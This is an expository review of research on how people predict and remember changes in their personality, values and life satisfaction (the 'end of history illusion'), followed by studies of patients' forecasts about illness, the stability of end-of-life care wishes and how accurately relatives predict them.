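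Quoidbach and colleagues also considered whether people looking back might understand words such as "agreeable" differently from people looking ahead. They asked 613 new participants both to look back and to look ahead, and again found that people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

Finally, Quoidbach and colleagues tested whether the illusion affects decisions, using 170 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Some participants would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week. They concluded that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes, in this case by 61 per cent.

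### Whether people remember their past selves correctly

To check whether people had exaggerated their past change, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate panel study that had measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two measurements was 0.52, where 1 means identical ratings. In the French sample, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change and to predict too little.

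However, the panel used a different personality questionnaire, which Jarrett counts among the serious problems with the research. Ratings made ten years apart differ partly because of passing moods and careless answers, so the panel's agreement would be below 1 even if nobody had changed. Someone who rates her present and past selves in one sitting is in the same mood for both, so if she remembered accurately, her two ratings should agree better than the panel's. The match between the two figures may therefore be a sign that people exaggerate past change. But the French questionnaire was very short, which adds random error and lowers agreement, so the figures cannot establish whether people do exaggerate.

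This objection applies less to the survey of preferences, which asked about facts such as a best friend's name. However, Jarrett notes that Quoidbach and colleagues cited no evidence that people remember their old preferences accurately. More than 200 people left a question about favourite films blank, probably because they could not remember, so the researchers dropped it.

Researchers can separate errors of memory from errors of prediction by measuring the same people before and after. But the result can depend on whether they count only the amount of change or also its direction, as Busseri and Harris explain in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (2020).

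### How a best guess hides expected change

Ellenberg's objection is to the predictions themselves, so it would hold even if everyone's memory were perfect. A woman whose five favourites each have a 40 per cent chance of changing will answer "the same" for each one. She therefore predicts no changes, although she should expect two (5 × 0.4). If the five chances are independent, the probability that all her favourites will stay the same is only 8 per cent.

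If a thousand people like her took the survey, they would all predict no changes. Ten years later, they would correctly remember an average of two changes each. The survey would show a wide gap between predicted and remembered change, although everyone had judged the chances correctly.

The 2013 blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* applies the objection to personality scores. Someone who scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion may expect to move 15 points in ten years but not know in which direction. They could end up at 35 or 65, so their best prediction is 50. The survey would record a predicted change of 0, although they expect a change of 15.

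More generally, if c is her present score, X is her uncertain future score and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, then

|E(X) − c| ≤ E|X − c|

The left side is the change implied by her best guess, which the survey records when people predict. The right side is the average amount of change that will actually occur, which the survey records when people look back accurately. The two are equal only if she is sure which direction she will change in.

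The blog post also reports that readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed some of the data and found that the illusion largely disappeared. The supplement to the original paper also suggests a weaker effect. Quoidbach and colleagues collected the answers about preferences on a four-point scale, from 1 ("certainly the same") to 4 ("certainly different"), then reduced them to "same" or "different" for clarity. On the original scale, the coefficient is only −0.06, an effect size of about 0.1 instead of 0.4.

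This drop is expected if the objection is right. On a four-point scale, the woman with a 40 per cent chance of changing each favourite can express her doubt by answering 2. Ten years later, 60 per cent of people like her will answer 1 and 40 per cent will answer 4, for an average of 2.2. The small remaining gap of 0.2 comes from rounding her answer to a whole number. The small gap in the real data might also be due to rounding.

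The panel check cannot resolve this objection. People's best guesses about their future scores tend to be closer to their present scores than their actual future scores will be. Even ideal forecasters could therefore show more agreement between present and predicted personality than the panel showed between its two measurements.

Quoidbach and colleagues thought that people might know they would change but not feel confident predicting how. They therefore asked 1,163 people either how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years or how much they would change over the next ten. People again predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

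This follow-up partly meets the objection, because people can answer "a lot" without saying how they will change. But some of them may have compared themselves with their most likely future self, which would again leave out the uncertain changes. There is also no record of how much anyone actually "changed as a person", so exaggerated memories could explain the whole gap. And the follow-up cannot show how much of the gap in the other surveys was due to mistaken predictions.

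The concert experiment avoids Ellenberg's objection, because a sensible price takes account of uncertainty. If a fan would pay $150 for a concert by a band she still loved and $20 if she had lost interest, and there is a 40 per cent chance of her losing interest, she should offer about $98. Jarrett objects that the two groups had different information. People whose favourite band dates from ten years ago may have disliked its later albums or already seen it several times, while people with a new favourite may hope that it will get even better. Participants also only said what they would pay, without buying tickets. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people overpay.

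### Proposed causes and cultural differences

Quoidbach and colleagues acknowledge their data cannot show what causes the illusion, but suggest two possibilities. People like to think that they have good personalities, admirable values and wise preferences, and that they know themselves well, so the prospect of further change may be unwelcome. Or they may find it hard to imagine how they will change and mistake this difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely. Jarrett objects that the first explanation overlooks the many people who are full of self-doubt.

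Comparisons between cultures suggest that memory matters more than either explanation implies. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (Guo and Spina, 2019) surveyed students in Britain and Macau. The table shows average differences between ratings for personality and values, and direct answers on a scale from 1 to 7 for the other measures.

| | British, remembered | British, expected | Chinese, remembered | Chinese, expected |
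|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, ten years | 1.75 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Values, ten years | 1.61 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Change as a person, ten years | 5.69 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 4.75 |
| Change as a person, one year | 4.87 | 3.83 | 4.39 | 4.36 |

British students remembered more change in the past than they expected in the future, while the differences between remembered and expected change among Chinese students were too small to be statistically reliable. The two groups expected similar amounts of change over ten years and differed mainly in how much they remembered. Guo and Spina therefore suggest that Westerners may overestimate how much they have changed.

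Most of these students were about 20, so they had to remember being children to answer the ten-year questions. They may well have changed more between 10 and 20 than they will between 20 and 30. The one-year question largely avoids this problem. The British gap remained on that question, although the difference between the two countries was only marginally significant.

Guo and Spina propose that people infer how much they have changed from how distant the past feels. British students felt further from their past selves than Chinese students did, while the two groups felt about equally far from their future selves. But in the ten-year survey of general change, this feeling of distance accounted for only about 0.08 points of a British gap of 1.14. Students' tendency to rate themselves above others did not explain the cultural difference.

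Haas and Omura (2021), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, define the illusion as reporting more past change than one predicts for the future. A person can meet that definition even if both the report and the prediction are accurate.

*We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes two studies. In the first, which used data from about 5,000 middle-aged people, both Americans and Japanese reported more past change in life satisfaction, family relationships and work than they expected in the future, but the difference was larger among Americans. Americans also tended to rate their past as worse than their present, while Japanese participants tended to rate their past as better. The second study, of just over 1,600 people, found a similar cultural difference for personality.

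Haas and Omura's results fit the explanation based on self-regard better than Guo and Spina's do. Americans with higher self-esteem showed a larger gap between past and future change, and people who felt they knew themselves clearly predicted less future change. These are correlations, so high self-esteem might lead people to exaggerate how much they have improved, or people who really have improved might have higher self-esteem as a result.

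### Other people and the effects of ageing

Jarrett asked whether people would also predict little change in others. In Renoult, Kopp and colleagues' *You'll change more than I will*, young adults rated how much they liked things associated with young people, such as chart music and adventure holidays, and with old people, such as jazz and bridge. They also predicted how much they would like these things at 70, and answered the same questions for a typical person of their own age and sex. They predicted more change for the typical person than for themselves.

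If the participants were a fair sample of young adults, they could not on average change less than their typical peer, so at least one set of predictions must be wrong. The result also counts against the idea that people simply find change hard to imagine, since a peer's life at 70 is at least as hard to imagine as one's own. But the participants may have assumed too readily that their peers would take up bridge, so their predictions for themselves could be the more accurate ones.

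People seem to predict less change for those they know better. *Predicting our own and others future preferences* reports that people predicted the least change for themselves, more for someone close to them and the most for a typical peer. For both themselves and their peers, they predicted less change than the difference between them and today's older adults. The study suggests that people could make more realistic predictions by imagining an older adult's current perspective. This might help them predict habits that come with age, but it could mislead them about music, because many of today's seventy-year-olds like the songs they grew up with, and today's young adults grew up with different ones.

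People use their beliefs about ageing to predict their own personalities. Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, asked 74 students to compare themselves with how they were ten years earlier, and 66 others with how they would be ten years later. Those looking ahead expected to become 1.06 points more dependable and self-disciplined on a seven-point scale, while those looking back remembered a gain of 0.24. For openness to new experiences, those looking back remembered a gain of 0.64, but those looking ahead expected no reliable change. Both patterns roughly match those in a meta-analysis of 92 studies that followed people over time.

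These students clearly expected to keep developing. Yet on all ten items, remembered changes varied more from person to person than expected changes. Students seem to have expected growing older to affect them in similar ways, but to have remembered more individual changes, with some becoming more outgoing and others less. A measure that ignores the direction of change counts all of these individual changes, most of which nobody could have foreseen.

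Gutral and colleagues also asked people to rate themselves and others at nine stages of life. People expected to change in much the same ways as everyone else, but to gain more of some good traits and lose less of others.

People who expect their values to change a lot can still be wrong about the direction of the change. In the first of four studies in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2020), 124 British undergraduates rated the importance of various values in their past, present and future. They expected to care more about values such as equality and helpfulness, and also more about values such as wealth and power. Earlier research shows that when people come to care more about one of these groups of values, they usually care less about the other. A student who expects to care more about both may therefore be wrong about one of them, even if she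 correctly predicts how much her values will change overall.

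## Studies that follow the same people over years

In some panel studies, people rate themselves, predict how they will rate themselves at a later time, and then rate themselves again at that time, so researchers can check the predictions without relying on memory.

### Predicted, remembered and actual change

For *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) surveyed 155 college students in December 2013 and again a year later. They also surveyed 203 students in their last weeks of college, in May 2016, and again four months later. In each group's first survey, participants rated their personality and values and predicted the ratings they would give in the second. In the second survey, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their earlier answers. The graduating students also took a ten-question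 knowledge quiz each time.

Measured by size regardless of direction, the change people predicted was much smaller than the change the later ratings showed (average effect size −0.72). People also remembered less change than the ratings showed (−0.51). Predicted and remembered change differed much less (−0.18). If the same pattern held in the 2013 surveys of expected and remembered change, people in those surveys understated how much they had changed in the past, whereas critics feared they had exaggerated it.

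The results differ when the direction of change is taken into account. Molouki and colleagues treated increases in traits and values as improvements, because a separate group of 100 people had said they would be pleased by nearly all of these increases. On average, people predicted more improvement than occurred (an effect size of 0.22), but remembered about as much as had occurred. The table shows the results for personality over one year, on a 100-point scale.

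| | People | Predicted change | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who declined | 78 | +3.62 | −12.25 | 15.87 too high |
| Those who improved | 77 | +7.73 | +13.07 | 5.34 too low |

Molouki and colleagues conclude that people neglect the possibility of decline. People who declined had expected to improve, and their errors were about three times as large as those of people who improved.

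However, this difference in errors could arise even if students were no worse at foreseeing decline than improvement. The 155 students predicted an average gain of 5.7 points and actually gained 0.3. If every student had predicted exactly 5.7, those who declined would have been 17.9 points too high and those who improved 7.4 points too low, a difference of 10.5 points, the same as in the table. The students' mistake was to expect a general improvement that did not happen. Someone who cannot tell whether she will become more or less conscientious should predict roughly no change.

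### How random error looks like change

Suppose a woman's true score for conscientiousness is 60 out of 100 and never changes. Each time she fills in the questionnaire, her mood and carelessness add a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two scores contains two such errors, so its standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction, is √(2/π) times this, or 11.3 points. If she correctly predicts that she will not change, she will appear to have underestimated her change by 11.3 points on average.

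Random error also makes real change look larger. If people's true scores move up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, they move by 8 points on average, but their questionnaire scores will move by an average of 13.8.

Predicted and remembered change contain less of this random error, because people rate their present self and their past or future self in one sitting. The error can therefore make both fall well short of actual change while leaving them close to each other, as Molouki and colleagues found.

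Molouki and colleagues measured the error in their personality questionnaires by giving them to a separate group twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.795 for a five-item questionnaire and 0.923 for a ten-item one. Personality can hardly change in two weeks, so the differences between the two sets are mostly error. With that much error, a person who never changed would appear to move by 0.51 standard deviations of people's scores on the five-item questionnaire and by 0.31 on the ten-item one. If scores on the five-item questionnaire have a standard deviation of 22 points, the error is the 10 points in the example above.

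The graduating students answered both questionnaires, which covered the same five traits over the same four months. They showed the general shortfall on the less reliable questionnaire but not on the more reliable one, as one would expect if random error produced much of the shortfall. The comparison is imperfect because one questionnaire used a 100-point slider and the other a seven-point scale. Molouki and colleagues say the discrepancy needs more careful investigation.

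The quiz has the same problem, even though it measures knowledge objectively. If a student has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores on two equally hard quizzes will differ by about 1.8 correct answers on average, without the student having learned or forgotten anything.

The effect size of −0.72 therefore overstates how badly people predict their own change, and the true shortfall in personality may be close to zero over a few months. Even with a perfect questionnaire, a person's best guess could still understate how much they expect to change. The finding that people are too optimistic is more reliable, because random errors in opposite directions cancel out when researchers average increases and decreases together. But the separate figures for people who declined and people who improved are both too extreme, since these groups include people whose first scores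 were, respectively, too high or too low by chance.

### The dispute over life satisfaction

Midlife in the United States (MIDUS) is a panel study of American adults. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, analysed the answers of 2,390 people who took part in three MIDUS surveys about nine years apart. At the second survey, when their average age was 55, participants rated their current life, their life ten years earlier and the life they expected to have ten years later, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best).

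Average satisfaction hardly changed across the three surveys (7.91, 7.98 and 7.94). But at the second survey, people remembered their satisfaction ten years earlier as 7.45 and predicted 8.20 for ten years later. Unlike the students, they exaggerated their past improvement as well as their future improvement.

Harris and Busseri also looked at individuals, and found that 37.7 per cent correctly predicted how much their satisfaction would change, 26.4 per cent expected too much change and 35.9 per cent expected too little. They concluded that, contrary to the end-of-history illusion, most people were either accurate or expected too much change. That is true, but more people expected too little change than too much, so an even larger majority, 74 per cent, were either accurate or expected too little.

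Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) analysed the same panel in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* and reached the opposite conclusion. Among 3,909 people, some of whom had made predictions at two surveys, life satisfaction changed by 0.15 points more than they had predicted. The underestimate was clear among people in their early forties to early seventies.

Quoidbach and colleagues argue that Harris and Busseri confused mean-level change, which is change in a group's average, with individual-level change, which is change within each person. Individuals can change a lot while the group's average stays the same. They compare this to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average position stays about the same although each lift keeps moving.

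For example, suppose three people each rate their lives 6 and predict that they will rate them 7 in ten years. At that point, two rate their lives 8 and one gives a 2. The average is still 6, so as a group they expected too much change. But their individual ratings changed by 2, 2 and 4 points, and each person had predicted a change of only 1, so all three expected too little.

In their reply, Busseri and Harris point out that they had reported results for individuals from the start. They think the real disagreement is about whether to count the direction of change, and show that data from the same 2,390 people support both conclusions.

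| How change is measured | Average predicted | Average experienced | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring direction | 0.82 | 0.97 | Too little change |
| Counting direction | +0.22 | −0.04 | Too much improvement |

The direction of the error also depended on age. People in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, those in their sixties were accurate on average, and those in their seventies expected too much decline. The oldest group may look more pessimistic than it was, because people who died or became too ill to answer could not report the decline they had predicted.

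The shortfall that Quoidbach and colleagues found is small enough for random error to explain. If predictions contained no error, an error with a standard deviation of about 0.55 points in each satisfaction rating would raise the average movement from 0.82 to 0.97. That is a small error on a scale of whole numbers, where someone torn between 7 and 8 has to choose one. Predictions do contain some error, which makes predicted change look larger, so the ratings may need more error than this to explain the shortfall. Even so, the shortfall is weak evidence that people underestimate how much their satisfaction will change.

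The correlations between surveys also suggest that much of the change in people's satisfaction did not last. Satisfaction at the first survey correlated at 0.46 with satisfaction at the second, and the second correlated at 0.52 with the third. If people had moved steadily away from their old levels, the correlation between the first and third surveys would have been about 0.24 (0.46 × 0.52), but it was 0.45. Many people must have moved away from their usual level and then back, or only seemed to move because they answered carelessly. People cannot be expected to predict such temporary changes years ahead.

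The forecasts also did badly on relative accuracy, because people's present satisfaction better predicted how they would later rank against others. People's predictions correlated at 0.36 with their satisfaction nine years later, while their present satisfaction correlated at 0.52. Even satisfaction at the first survey, eighteen years before the third, correlated at 0.45. Age explains part of this, because older people predicted declines that did not happen. After adjusting for age, the correlations are about 0.40 for people's predictions and 0.51 for their present satisfaction.

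### What people believe about personality in general

People may expect too much change in some things and too little in others. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between ages 15 and 90. These included five broad personality traits, life satisfaction, income and health. The researchers then measured how the averages changed with age among 166,971 people in eight panels from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands.

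The Americans rated personality traits among the most stable characteristics, and extraversion as the most stable of all. In the panels, average extraversion was 0.78 standard deviations lower at 90 than at 15. This was a larger change than the fall in life satisfaction (0.51) or the rise in personal income (0.46), which they had both rated as more changeable. Their ratings correlated at 0.59 with the differences between the two ages, so they were not simply guessing. But relative to the other characteristics, they overestimated the stability of all five personality traits and tended to underestimate the stability of life satisfaction and similar feelings.

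This fits the MIDUS results, in which people expected their average satisfaction to change when it did not. However, Wright and colleagues asked about people in general, so their survey does not test whether people can predict their own personalities. They suggest that people would underestimate their own change even more, because they usually expect others to change more than themselves. The survey also does not show how much change people expected, because its scale ran from no change to "a lot". The researchers could only compare the order of the characteristics and how far each was from the average.

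Random errors largely cancel out in averages over thousands of people, but they also widen the spread of scores, which makes a given change look smaller when researchers express it in standard deviations. When Wright and colleagues corrected for this, the changes became somewhat larger, and people still ranked personality traits too low in their estimates.

Wright and colleagues also added up every yearly rise and fall in each trait's average. For conscientiousness, the total was 1.91 standard deviations, although the average was only 0.48 higher at age 90 than at 15. The total is less reliable than the difference between those two ages, because any chance variation in a year's average adds to it.

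### What people want in a partner

In 2006, 382 single adults in a Berlin speed-dating study rated how important 58 qualities were in an ideal partner. For *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* (2023), Driebe, Stern and colleagues contacted them again about 13 years later and analysed the answers of 204 people, by then aged 46 on average. They grouped the qualities into eight types, such as warmth, attractiveness, status and an interest in family life.

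The average correlation between people's old and new preferences was 0.42. This measures whether the people who cared most about a quality in 2006 still cared most about it in 2019. Each person's ranking of the eight types was more stable, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this stability reflects preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as valuing warmth above status. After Driebe and colleagues removed this common pattern, the correlation was 0.53.

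Preferences changed more among people who had become parents or intended to than among those who had no children and did not want any. The average correlation between old and new preferences was 0.32 in the first group and 0.54 in the second. The first group came to care more about a partner's interest in family life, while the second seemed to care less. The study does not establish whether having children changed what people wanted, or whether people whose wishes were changing decided to have children. Either way, people who do not know whether they will have children have good reason to be unsure what they will want in a partner.

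Driebe and colleagues asked people how their preferences had changed, not how they would change. For most types of quality, about half or more of the participants thought their preferences had not changed. The correlation between remembered and actual change averaged 0.20. It was highest for an interest in family life, at 0.45, and close to zero for intelligence and status. On average, people thought status had become less important to them, but it had become slightly more important.

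Random error in the measure of actual change makes this correlation too low. Correcting for that error, estimated from how consistently people rated related qualities, would raise the average only from 0.20 to about 0.25. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because people's single answers about how each preference had changed also contain error. But the participants still had little idea how most of their preferences had changed, even though they had just filled in a calendar of their homes, jobs and relationships to help them remember. Memories are therefore a poor standard for judging forecasts in surveys, at least for preferences of this kind.

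### How far values move

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, measured the values of 1,599 Dutch people seven times over 12 years. On average, answers given one year apart correlated at 0.53, and answers given twelve years apart at 0.44. Most of the apparent change therefore showed up within a year, when few people's principles can have changed much. If the one-year correlation is below 1 only because of random error and passing circumstances, the lasting part of people's values correlates at about 0.83 (0.44 ÷ 0.53) over the remaining eleven years. On this rough estimate, values change, but much less than comparing two questionnaires would suggest.

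Values changed most among Millennials, the youngest generation in the panel. Leijen and colleagues compared how each person ranked nine values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.48 for Millennials and 0.64 for baby boomers. Millennials came to care more about helping others, equality, independence and security, and less about excitement and power. The oldest generation's average priorities hardly changed.

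Studies in Germany found a similar pattern over longer periods. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used an 18-year panel of 1,209 highly educated peace activists and a 26-year panel of 19,566 people from the general population. In both, people's values kept changing up to about age 40. On average, people came to care more about others' welfare and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. Openness to change declined steadily in the general population but not among the activists.

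None of these three panel studies collected forecasts, but their results can show which expectations are unlikely to come true for most people. The British undergraduates whom Foad, Maio and Hanel surveyed expected to care more about equality, wealth and power in the future. If they change as the Dutch and German participants did, they will be right about equality but wrong about wealth and power. These are average changes, so any one student may still be more ambitious at forty than she is now.

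## Patients' predictions about illness and end-of-life care

A serious illness can change a person's life more in a month than ageing does in ten years. People still have to predict how they would live with it when they choose between treatments whose effects they have never felt, and when doctors encourage them to say in advance what care they would want near death.

### Life on dialysis

Healthy people usually rate life with an illness as worse than patients do. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, cite a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Healthy people may imagine illness too bleakly, or patients may describe their lives too favourably, for instance because they don't want to complain to their carers.

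Riis and colleagues measured the moods of 49 dialysis patients, who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, participants rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant) when a handheld computer beeped at random times. At the end, everyone estimated their mood in a typical week and imagined living on dialysis. The healthy group imagined having been on it for at least a year.

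| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ratings in the moment | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own typical week, as estimated at the end | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Life on dialysis, as imagined | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Life without kidney disease, as imagined | 1.16 | – |

Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.05 points, from 0.67 to −0.38. The measured difference in mood between dialysis patients and healthy people was only 0.13 points and was not statistically significant. Because the sample was small, the true difference could be about 0.3 points, but even that is less than a third of what healthy people expected.

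The patients did not exaggerate how well they felt. On average, they remembered the week as they had rated it, whereas healthy people remembered their week as worse than they had reported.

But patients also overestimated how much their illness affected their mood. They thought their mood would be 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above what healthy people reported. Riis and colleagues suggest that they may have imagined the joy of recovering rather than the ordinary experience of being well. A patient who makes this mistake may accept too much risk in an operation meant to restore her health.

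An important limitation is that none of the healthy people went on to need dialysis, so the study compares their forecasts with other people's experiences. The patients had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average, so the study cannot show how people feel in the first weeks. Only 35 per cent of eligible patients agreed to take part, though those who declined reported a similar average mood in a short questionnaire. Weekly averages also hide bad days. *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease* found that patients had worse symptoms on dialysis days.

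People also care about things other than their mood. Riis and colleagues acknowledge that people may fear illness because it threatens their achievements or identity. A pilot who dreads dialysis because she would have to stop flying may be right about what she would lose, even if she would be in a good mood most of the time.

### Colostomies, disability and pain

People who used to have a condition may judge it differently from people who still have it. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, including 100 whose colostomy had since been reversed. The researchers used the time trade-off, which measures how much of their remaining life people would give up to be healthy. Someone who would exchange ten years with a colostomy for eight healthy years values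 life with a colostomy at 0.8. Former patients valued that life much lower than current patients did.

The former patients may have forgotten how well they had adapted. But people whose colostomies were reversed may also have had a harder time with them, or less reason to get used to something they expected to be temporary. Researchers would need to question the same patients before and after reversal to separate these explanations.

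People do not always adapt fully to disability. The psychologist Richard Lucas used panel studies from Germany and Britain to compare people's life satisfaction before and after they became disabled, and found lasting declines. Because the studies followed the same people over time, they are stronger evidence about adaptation than comparisons between patients and healthy volunteers. People could still overpredict these declines. For example, someone might expect a disability to lower her life satisfaction by three points when it permanently lowers it by one.

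Healthy people may even be too optimistic about some conditions. *A reversal in the public/patient discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) found that pain patients valued life with pain less than people without pain did. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign, so others can easily underestimate it.

### How often treatment wishes change

An advance directive states what treatment a person would want if she could no longer decide, so it is most useful if her wishes last. In their review *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) found that more than 70 per cent of wishes stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Wishes were more stable among seriously ill people than among older adults without serious illness. They were also more stable among people who were better educated or had planned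 their care in advance. People who wanted to refuse a treatment changed their minds less often than people who wanted to receive one.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a newer and less reassuring review, covered 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, at least half the patients changed a wish or goal at least once. Planning care in advance did not clearly make wishes more stable.

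The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues counted anyone whose answer changed at least once, and this share tends to rise each time researchers repeat the question. Suppose every patient has a settled wish but gives the opposite answer 10 per cent of the time, because of a bad day or a misread question. Then 18 per cent of patients will appear to change over two interviews and 52 per cent over seven, although nobody's wish has changed. The share rises by about 7 percentage points per extra interview, which happens to match the increase that Murali and colleagues estimated from the 15 best studies.

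Murali and colleagues found no such increase with longer follow-up. If patients were steadily adopting new values, longer studies should find more change, so this result suggests that the changes reflect temporary states and random error. However, the analysis included only 15 studies, which differed greatly, and Murali and colleagues rightly call their estimates exploratory.

Individual changes can also cancel out in group figures, as they do in panel studies of personality. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports how frail older people rated the importance of several goals over 24 weeks. The share who considered living longer important was 43 per cent at the start, 32 per cent at 12 weeks and 39 per cent at the end. Yet only 61 per cent of them gave this goal a stable rating, compared with 86 per cent for being comfortable. A doctor could therefore rely more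 on an old statement about comfort than on one about living longer.

### The will to live from day to day

Short-lived changes in how patients feel are easiest to see when researchers question them often. In *Will to live in the terminally ill* (Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues, 1999), 168 cancer patients in palliative care rated their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line.

Patients' ratings of their will to live typically changed by under 10 millimetres, whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours and 68 over 30 days. These largest changes exaggerate instability, because a single careless mark can produce one. Still, most patients' will to live seems fairly steady on most days, with occasional large swings. Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general wellbeing were the main predictors of will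 to live, and their importance shifted as death approached.

Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, collected daily ratings of their will to live from 107 patients in Portugal and Spain for up to 30 days. They classified 54 per cent as having a consistently strong will to live, 17 per cent a moderate one and 4 per cent a weak one. It declined in 22 per cent and grew in 3 per cent. They fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings, so a patient who despaired for a week and then recovered could still count as steady. Someone who asks to stop treatment may therefore be having a bad week that the overall trend doesn't show.

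### Three reasons for a changed wish

Suppose a man with heart disease writes that he never wants a ventilator, but accepts one two years later. He may have mispredicted his feelings, expecting life as an invalid to be unbearable and then finding it tolerable. He may temporarily be so breathless and frightened that he would accept anything. Or his values may have changed for good, and he now cares more about time with his grandchildren than about his independence.

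A patient may also change his choice without changing his values because he has learned something, such as that he will need a ventilator for only three days. Murali and colleagues found three studies in which patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their wishes.

Loewenstein (2005) applied projection bias to medicine in *Projection Bias in Medical Decision Making*, and Murali and colleagues use the idea to explain why wishes change. Suppose a woman in severe pain would rate her life at 2 out of 10 if the pain continued, but at 8 once doctors had controlled it. If she projects her present pain onto the future and gives both ratings equal weight, she predicts that she will rate her life at 5 once the pain is controlled. If she thinks an exhausting treatment is worthwhile only for a life rated above 6, she might refuse it, even though she would have been glad of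 it a week later.

There is only weak evidence that projection bias causes most changes in patients' wishes. If it did, wishes should change when health does, but Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the two in the nine studies that looked for one. Murali and colleagues did find links with health, but some conflicted. In one study, patients with poor wellbeing were less likely to change their minds about where they wanted to die, and in another they were more likely to.

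To tell the three causes apart, researchers need more than a record of wishes on two dates.

| Cause | What should happen to the new wish | What researchers need to record |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken forecast of feelings | It lasts as long as life with the illness is better or worse than expected | Predicted feelings before the illness and actual feelings during it |
| Passing state | It fades when the pain, fear or low mood does | Wishes and symptoms together, many times |
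| Settled change of values | It lasts through good and bad days and fits the patient's other choices | Values separately from treatment wishes, over months or years |

Daily ratings like those of Chochinov and colleagues can reveal passing states, but they cannot prove that a symptom changed a patient's wish to live, and they don't measure whether the patient wants a treatment such as a ventilator. A stronger test would randomly assign some patients to earlier relief of a symptom and then compare the groups' treatment wishes. This resembles the experiment in which heroin-dependent patients priced a future dose before and after their regular one. Severe pain that never stops could still look like a settled change of values.

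Researchers would have to follow people from before the illness to detect mistaken forecasts. The dialysis study recorded forecasts but not treatment wishes, and surveys of treatment wishes typically do not ask people how they expect to feel. Researchers have also seldom studied lasting changes in values. The review *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found only four studies of general goals, because most researchers asked about specific treatments. *Same, same, but different?* (Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman, 2021) took a more promising approach by examining older people's reasoning as well as their priorities. A patient's reasons can help show whether a preference changed because of new values or new information, although people do not always know why they changed their minds.

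### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

When patients can no longer decide, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and relatives or other chosen representatives predicted their answers. The predictions were right 68 per cent of the time.

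This accuracy is better than chance, but it may not show much knowledge of the individual. If 70 per cent of patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always guessed "refuse" would be right 70 per cent of the time. For this reason, some researchers have proposed algorithms that predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people.

According to *I Wish I Knew*, discussing end-of-life care in advance may not make relatives significantly more accurate about what a patient would want, but it does make them less likely to say that they don't know. Some families may therefore become more confident without being better informed.

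Relatives may also have different priorities from patients. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 52 per cent of family members but only 37 per cent of patients chose living longer as a priority, while 65 per cent of family members and 88 per cent of patients chose independence in daily activities. A doctor who relied on the families' answers would have overestimated these patients' concern for survival and underestimated their concern for independence.

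A patient's own earlier statement is probably at least as good a guide as a relative's guess, since more than 70 per cent of wishes had not changed in most of the studies Auriemma and colleagues reviewed. That figure is not strictly comparable with the one for relatives' accuracy, because relatives had to predict what patients wanted at the time, whereas the studies of stability compared patients' answers months or years apart. A relative at the bedside also knows things the patient could not have known when she wrote her directive, such as how the illness has turned out.

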